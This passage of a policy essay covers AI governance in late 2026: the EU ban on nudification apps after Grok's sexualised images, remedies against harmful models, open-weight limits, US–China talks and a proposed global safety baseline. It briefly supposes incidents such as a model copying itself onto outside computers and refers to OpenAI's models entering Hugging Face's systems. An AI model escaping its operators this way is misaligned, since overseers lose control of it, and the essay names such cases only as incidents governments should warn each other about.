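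The ban would not cover everything that people did with Grok. It excludes realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so it would generally not apply to a fake picture of a real woman in a bikini. She would have to rely on other laws, such as privacy laws.

The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, it is the lower of the two. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore pay at most €140,000.

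National authorities and the AI Office enforce the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, and victims can complain to them or go to court. On the day it took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping these apps from spreading, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

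On the afternoon the EU's ban on AI nudification took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available there. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that the sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The tenth site, which was under Estonian law, seemed to be no longer available. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the authorities had known since July when it would start.

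Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce its existing laws. She has a point about X, because the Digital Services Act already required the company to deal with these risks. But that law's duty to assess systemic risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines, so the new ban gives regulators a more direct way to act against small nudification sites.

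### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How fast it can work | Whom it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local blocking | Hours or days | Mostly people in one country | Users elsewhere can still make images of them |
| Worldwide fix | Hours for a filter, longer for retraining | Users and victims everywhere | Users may find a way around it |
| Withdrawal | Hours, if the provider runs the model | Users and victims everywhere | Harmless uses stop too |
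| Fine | Months or years | Future victims, if it changes companies' behaviour | It doesn't stop the harm by itself |

Local blocking is the only remedy that a country like Indonesia can impose without the provider's help. It puts pressure on the company and can keep a dangerous chatbot away from local children, but it is much less effective at protecting people from strangers who use the product to harm them.

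For sexual deepfakes, a worldwide fix is the minimum. Withdrawal is better while the provider works on the fix, and it can be limited to one feature. On the first day, X could have switched off one Grok feature worldwide, the editing of photos of people, and left the rest running. Withdrawing a whole model is much more disruptive, because a bank in Nairobi may depend on it for customer service. If the previous version was safer, the provider can restore it instead.

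A fine comes too late to help the first victims, but without one, a company may decide that a scandal is good for business. Elon Musk praised the growth in X's user numbers while the images were spreading.

None of these remedies removes the pictures people have already posted or saved. Victims need platforms to delete them quickly and to stop others from uploading them again. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act in the United States has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

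### Open-weight models that people have already downloaded

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in an afternoon. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the provider can't switch off their copies, filter their requests or see how they use it. Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and 99% of them delete it when the provider asks. That leaves 500 people with copies, and each can make more. Releasing a safer version or fining the provider wouldn't change those copies.

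EU rules partly reflect this. Under the Code, a provider's duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends when it makes them public. The new ban requires providers to correct misuse only as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, and the regulation gives open-source release as an example.

Governments and companies can still reduce the harm. Sites that host the weights can stop offering them, which makes the model harder to find for people who don't have it yet. The provider can publish a warning and a safer replacement. A bank that runs its own copy will probably switch, but only if it hears about the problem, so providers should let business users sign up for safety notices.

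Authorities can also act against the services that people build with the model. Most people who want a fake nude image use an app or a website rather than running a model at home. That service needs a hosting company, a payment company and usually an app store or search engine that lists it, and each of those companies can cut it off. Police can pursue the people who make the images, whichever model they used.

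For other dangers, it may be easier to protect the target. If a downloaded model is good at finding software flaws, companies can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, firms that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers and orders more carefully. These measures cost money and will not stop some attackers.

An open-weight provider can also offer a new model only through its own servers for the first few months, which lets it withdraw the model during that time. If serious problems appear, it can fix the model or decide not to release the weights.

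## Whether one global baseline is feasible

Governments responded separately to Grok's sexualised images. Some blocked Grok, while others set deadlines or opened investigations. A global baseline would have given them all the same minimum rule to enforce from the first day.

Whether one global baseline is feasible depends on what it would require, how anyone would measure compliance, who would punish a breach, and which countries would take part. Governments are much closer to agreeing on what to require than on who would punish a breach.

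### What governments can agree on

The content of countries' AI rules overlaps more than the rhetoric suggests. The laws and voluntary schemes that CSIS compared follow the same basic procedure, and China also requires providers to assess a chatbot before launch. At the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC) in Shenzhen, President Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

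The overlap does not extend to political content. China's filing standard covers political content in detail but doesn't explicitly mention biological weapons. A list that both China and the EU could sign would be short and would leave out political speech.

Work on measurement is about half done. The Network's shared guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of capability, and China isn't a member. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In AsiaOne's account of an interview afterwards, he discussed military AI, chips and trade, but not testing (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

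No international body can enforce a baseline, and the US government, which has the most influence over the leading providers, doesn't want one to. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Trump vowed in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. IANS quoted him as opposing "robust" regulation, which would also include strict national laws. But Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) ("Trump opposed 'globalist regulation' of AI at the APEC summit in China") supports the "globalist" wording. Enforcement would therefore stay with national regulators.

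As for who takes part, the forums with the most members have so far bound them to the least.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

| Forum | Who joined | Who stayed out or objected | What binds anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Open to every UN member; 40 experts sit on the panel | The United States voted against the panel's membership | Nothing |
| AI summits | Nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed the 2026 declaration, including the United States, China and Britain | The United States and Britain refused to sign in 2025 | Nothing |
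| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7, more than 50 supporting countries, and about 20 organisations that reported in the first round | China and its developers | Nothing; reporting is voluntary |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Everyone else | Political promises |
| Dumfries House Principles | People from six named American and British companies, and others | No Chinese company among those named | Nothing |

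The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's experts write a yearly report on the scientific evidence about AI, but they may not tell governments what to do. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. At the Dialogue, governments compare their policies. The UN scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI. Their main advantage is that they give a seat to countries like Peru, which have none in the Network or the G7.

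The AI summits began at Bletchley in 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed a declaration that put more weight on access to AI and economic growth. Its practical proposals, such as a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy, are voluntary. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

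The G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan started in 2023, produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first round. The common format makes companies easier to compare, but nobody checks whether the answers are true.

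#### The United States and China

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collected the views of specialists, who saw only "uncertain promise" in the new channels for dialogue. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful, saying the visit had put AI on a more pragmatic footing.

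The second meeting, in Washington in September, produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the United States and China to warn each other about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) said it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

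According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This agreement is broader than the pledge Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

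The rivalry between the US and China continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A dispute over tariffs could easily end the AI talks as well.

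#### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his Scottish estate, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, then ran three months of confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) says their themes include prudence at the frontier, human accountability, care for the environment and fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, and that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

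It isn't clear which companies have signed the principles, which makes it hard to hold any of them to account. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation calls them participants. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, found no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. The principles could still be useful if someone turns them into tests. Sir John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers would have to do that by settling who is accountable at each stage and by testing and monitoring AI systems as they change.

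### A treaty with inspectors

Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for a stronger global baseline. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most capable AI projects might eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea soon afterwards.

The IAEA's system depends on counting nuclear material. A country declares how much it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors measure the material, attach seals, install cameras and return to check whether any is missing. They focus particularly on quantities large enough to make a bomb, which the agency puts at about 8 kg of plutonium. If the figures don't match, the agency's board can refer the country to the UN Security Council.

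For AI, the nearest equivalent of plutonium is the specialised chip. Suppose a company uses Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40% of that in practice. With 30,000 chips, the run would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

A site of that size draws roughly 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes, so it is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and examine records of how the company used them. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would need only 3,000 chips for the same period, which would fit in an ordinary data centre.

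Chips are harder to police than plutonium. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and an inspector looking at the racks can't tell which they are doing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing when the inspectors return. Better chips and training methods also keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

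Even nuclear inspections have failed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under inspection, and outsiders understood its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Governments responded to the Iraqi case by offering inspectors wider access, but only in 1997, four decades after the IAEA began work, whereas providers can replace a frontier model within months.

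The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed it. Parties promise to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. But each party can choose how to apply the treaty to private companies, and national security is exempt. The treaty also has no inspectors and doesn't require tests of frontier models, so a government could comply fully without knowing whether a chatbot helps people make weapons.

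### Routes without inspectors

A club of like-minded states could move faster because fewer governments would have to agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2024 for a coalition of democracies that would protect its lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that supported it. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more open design, in which an international body certifies countries rather than companies. Members could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, or stop selling those countries chips.

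The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, is a club with influence well beyond its members. It has 40 members and no treaty, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, partly because banks become wary of countries it publicly lists as weak performers. An AI club would have less power over models that anyone can download. A bank in Nairobi, for example, could run a Chinese open-weight model without any member's permission. The club would also need the United States, but the US testing centre has instructions to guard against foreign regulation, and the US government briefly kept new models from British testers during the Mythos dispute.

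A narrow agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier developers. Bessent said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A useful precedent is the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. It had no inspectors, but officers from the two sides met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. A similar agreement on AI could list the incidents that require a warning, such as a model that copies itself onto outside computers or helps someone try to make a pathogen, and name the officials who must respond to those warnings.

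The weakness is that the two governments would protect themselves first. Neither has much reason to use a crisis channel when a chatbot tells Kenyan parents the wrong dose of a medicine. They might also agree to keep an incident quiet, which would leave every other country worse informed than a public argument would.

One advantage of technical standards is that China and the United States already sit on the same committees. Each member country gets one vote in ISO and IEC, so in theory Kenya's vote counts as much as either of theirs. World Trade Organization rules give the resulting standards some legal force, because governments generally have to base technical regulations for goods on relevant international standards, but it is uncertain how far this applies to online chatbots. Microsoft and the World Internet Conference have both called for comparable evaluation methods, which makes this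 the route with the broadest support. But standards take years to write, and the experts who write them usually work for companies that can afford to send them. A standard can also specify how to count dangerous answers without setting a limit on how many are acceptable.

The remaining route to a global baseline needs no agreement between governments. Companies often apply EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than several, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Company promises, such as the White House accord, can also spread as rivals copy one another.

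The Brussels effect works best for changes to the trained model, because providers can easily vary filters and account rules by country. People outside Europe also have no vote on European rules. A provider that finds the rules too strict can withhold a product from Europe instead of improving it for everyone.

### The case against a baseline

Rivalry is the most obvious obstacle. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. A government that thinks this way will reject any rule that slows its own companies more than the other side's, and each side tends to suspect that every rule will slow its own companies more. Rivals have still agreed on rules that place little burden on either side. A duty to report incidents or publish a risk assessment doesn't stop anyone from training a better model.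 A 30-day wait before release is harder to agree on, even if it applies to both sides.

Verification is another problem, because honest companies could end up following rules that others only pretend to follow. Outsiders can't see a model that a company uses only internally, and they can't be sure that the version it submitted for testing is the one it sells. That is a good reason to start with duties that outsiders can check without access to a data centre. For example, a nurse in Nairobi can find out in a minute whether a chatbot gives a working Kenyan helpline, and a journalist can see whether a risk assessment is on a company's website.

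A common rule can also stop countries from learning from one another. California replaced its first law on companion chatbots within a year, and the EU's compute threshold was out of date by the time the Commission could enforce it. If every country had adopted those rules by treaty, changing them might have taken a decade.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already controls without asking every parliament to ratify the change. An AI baseline could work similarly, with broad duties in the main text and test methods and numbers in an annex that members revise every six months. The baseline should also set only minimums, so that a country with a better idea can try it first.

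The objection that rich countries would dominate is the hardest to answer, because they already employ most of the testers and their companies own most of the models. A baseline they wrote might cover cyberattacks on banks in great detail but omit chatbots that misunderstand Kiswahili. Inviting poorer countries to comment on a finished draft wouldn't change much.

An AI agreement could copy two features of the ozone treaty. If the treaty's members have to vote on tighter limits, the change needs two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The treaty also has a fund that helps developing countries meet their obligations. The American government would probably dislike the voting rule, since it would give other countries a veto over requirements for American companies. But without a rule like this, poorer countries would have little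 reason to treat the baseline as their own.

### Countries that use the models but neither build nor test them

Peru has had an AI law since 2023, but it lacks people who can test a frontier model and a way to make a foreign provider comply. Kenya is slightly better off because it belongs to the Network and took part in the joint tests, but neither country builds frontier models.

As an APEC member, Peru was represented in Shenzhen when Trump promised to resist regulation. At the same meeting, Xi offered $20 million for APEC cooperation in areas including digital technology, clean energy and small businesses. That is only twice the small American testing centre's annual funding. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is also courting other countries with open-source AI. A government with little money may value a capable free model more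 than a part in safety talks.

Countries with small markets have good reason to want both access to frontier models and protection from their risks. An overly demanding baseline could lead providers to skip a small market or drop its smaller languages. Without a baseline, providers have little reason to test in Quechua, which several million people speak in Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador. A requirement that applies everywhere is particularly valuable to Peru, because a provider can't easily punish it for a rule that all the provider's large markets share.

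Peru also has options that don't depend on a global agreement. It could require any chatbot that its ministries buy to meet the baseline, since even a small government is a useful customer. It could share a team of Quechua testers with Bolivia and Ecuador, and rely on British or American test results for weapons and hacking. These steps would give Peru little influence over how a provider trains its next model, but they would help Peruvian officials find out which products fail their citizens, and the officials could publish the results.

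### A candidate baseline

A baseline that governments might accept has to be short, avoid political speech and leave enforcement to each jurisdiction. This one would apply to every provider of a frontier model:

1. Publish a risk assessment by the day of release.
2. Let outside testers check the model for help with weapons and cyberattacks.
3. Test the safeguards in every language the product supports.
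4. Tell every government whose residents are at risk about a serious incident within 72 hours.
5. Prevent sexual conversations with children and respond properly to signs of suicide risk.
6. Be able to withdraw the model or a feature, and offer a new open-weight model only through the provider's own servers for the first few months.

The table compares the six items with existing policy. "Partly" means that a jurisdiction requires something similar but narrower.

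| Item | EU | California | US federal government | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Published risk assessment | Partly: public summary only if needed | Requires | No rule | Partly: filed, not published | Partly: sent to the ministry | Encourages |
| 2. Outside testing | Partly: the Code requires it, with exceptions | Rejected as a duty | Encourages, but rejects a licence | Partly: officials test, mainly for other harms | No rule | Encourages |
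| 3. Every supported language | Encourages | No rule | No rule | Requires | Encourages | Encourages |
| 4. Incident notice | Partly: to EU officials | Partly: to state officials | No general rule | Partly: cybersecurity incidents | Partly: a system to monitor and respond | No general rule |
| 5. Children and suicide risk | Partly: bans systems that make child abuse images | Requires for companion chatbots | No general rule | Requires for human-like services | Not in its AI law | Not in its AI law |
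| 6. Withdrawal and staged release | Partly: officials can order withdrawal | Rejected a shutdown duty in 2024 | Partly: has used export law | Partly: officials can block a service | Partly: officials can order suspension | Not in its AI law |

In the language row, "encourages" means that the EU, South Korea and Japan joined the Network's multilingual tests but did not make them mandatory. The American column describes domestic policy. The Trump administration would probably reject any of the six items if an international body tried to impose it, even those it accepts as voluntary practice.

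No item is compulsory everywhere, but risk assessment comes close. The EU, California, China and South Korea all make providers of at least some models assess their risks. They differ mainly in who can read the results. A first version of the baseline could require providers to send the assessment to any participating government that asks for it, which would give Peru access to a document it can't demand today. A later version could require publication.

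Language testing looks like the easiest requirement to include in a global baseline. Only China requires it now, but no government has stated an objection, and it is cheap for a frontier company. Suppose a provider tests 2,000 prompts in each of 20 languages, and two people grade every answer. At three minutes per grade, the 80,000 grades would take 4,000 hours and cost $120,000 at $30 an hour. Writing and translating the prompts would cost more, but even several times that amount is trivial for a company with $5 billion in revenue. A start-up might need help from a government institute. Providers would probably object that they would have to publish embarrassing results or remove languages from the list they support.

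Incident notice could also build on an existing agreement, since even the United States and China have agreed to warn each other. A baseline would need to add a duty to warn other countries. Governments could agree on a one-page form and a common list of incidents that require a warning, then keep their own longer reports and deadlines. The hospitals in Nairobi that use a faulty agent would then no longer depend on someone in California choosing to warn them.

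Outside testing will be much harder to agree on. The Trump administration accepts it as long as it remains voluntary, California's legislators have already dropped it once, and intelligence agencies will want to keep their tests secret. A workable compromise would let a provider choose from a list of approved testers in several countries and require it to publish who tested the model and for how long. For now, only the EU and perhaps a few allies seem likely to make even this compromise compulsory.

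Governments already agree that sexual conversations with children are harmful, so they would argue only about how much the fifth item should require providers to do. The baseline should leave out age limits and non-sexual romance because countries already disagree about them.

Most governments already claim some power to stop a service, so requiring developers to be able to withdraw one shouldn't divide them much. They would disagree more about requiring staged release of open-weight models, because Chinese developers compete by giving their models away and many American companies build on those models. Countries that depend on free weights might side with the Chinese developers. Governments could limit the staged-release requirement to models that cross a capability limit for weapons or hacking, which would exempt most open-weight releases.

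A baseline of only risk assessments, language tests and incident notices would have done little to stop people from using Grok to undress strangers in images. xAI could have met it by publishing a weak assessment, testing the image feature in 20 languages and reporting the scandal on time. The power to order a worldwide withdrawal would have helped more, but governments are least likely to give one another that power. The other three duties are easier to agree on, and they would have helped more when OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems in July, because European officials would have received a direct warning within 72 hours instead of relying on a company blog post.
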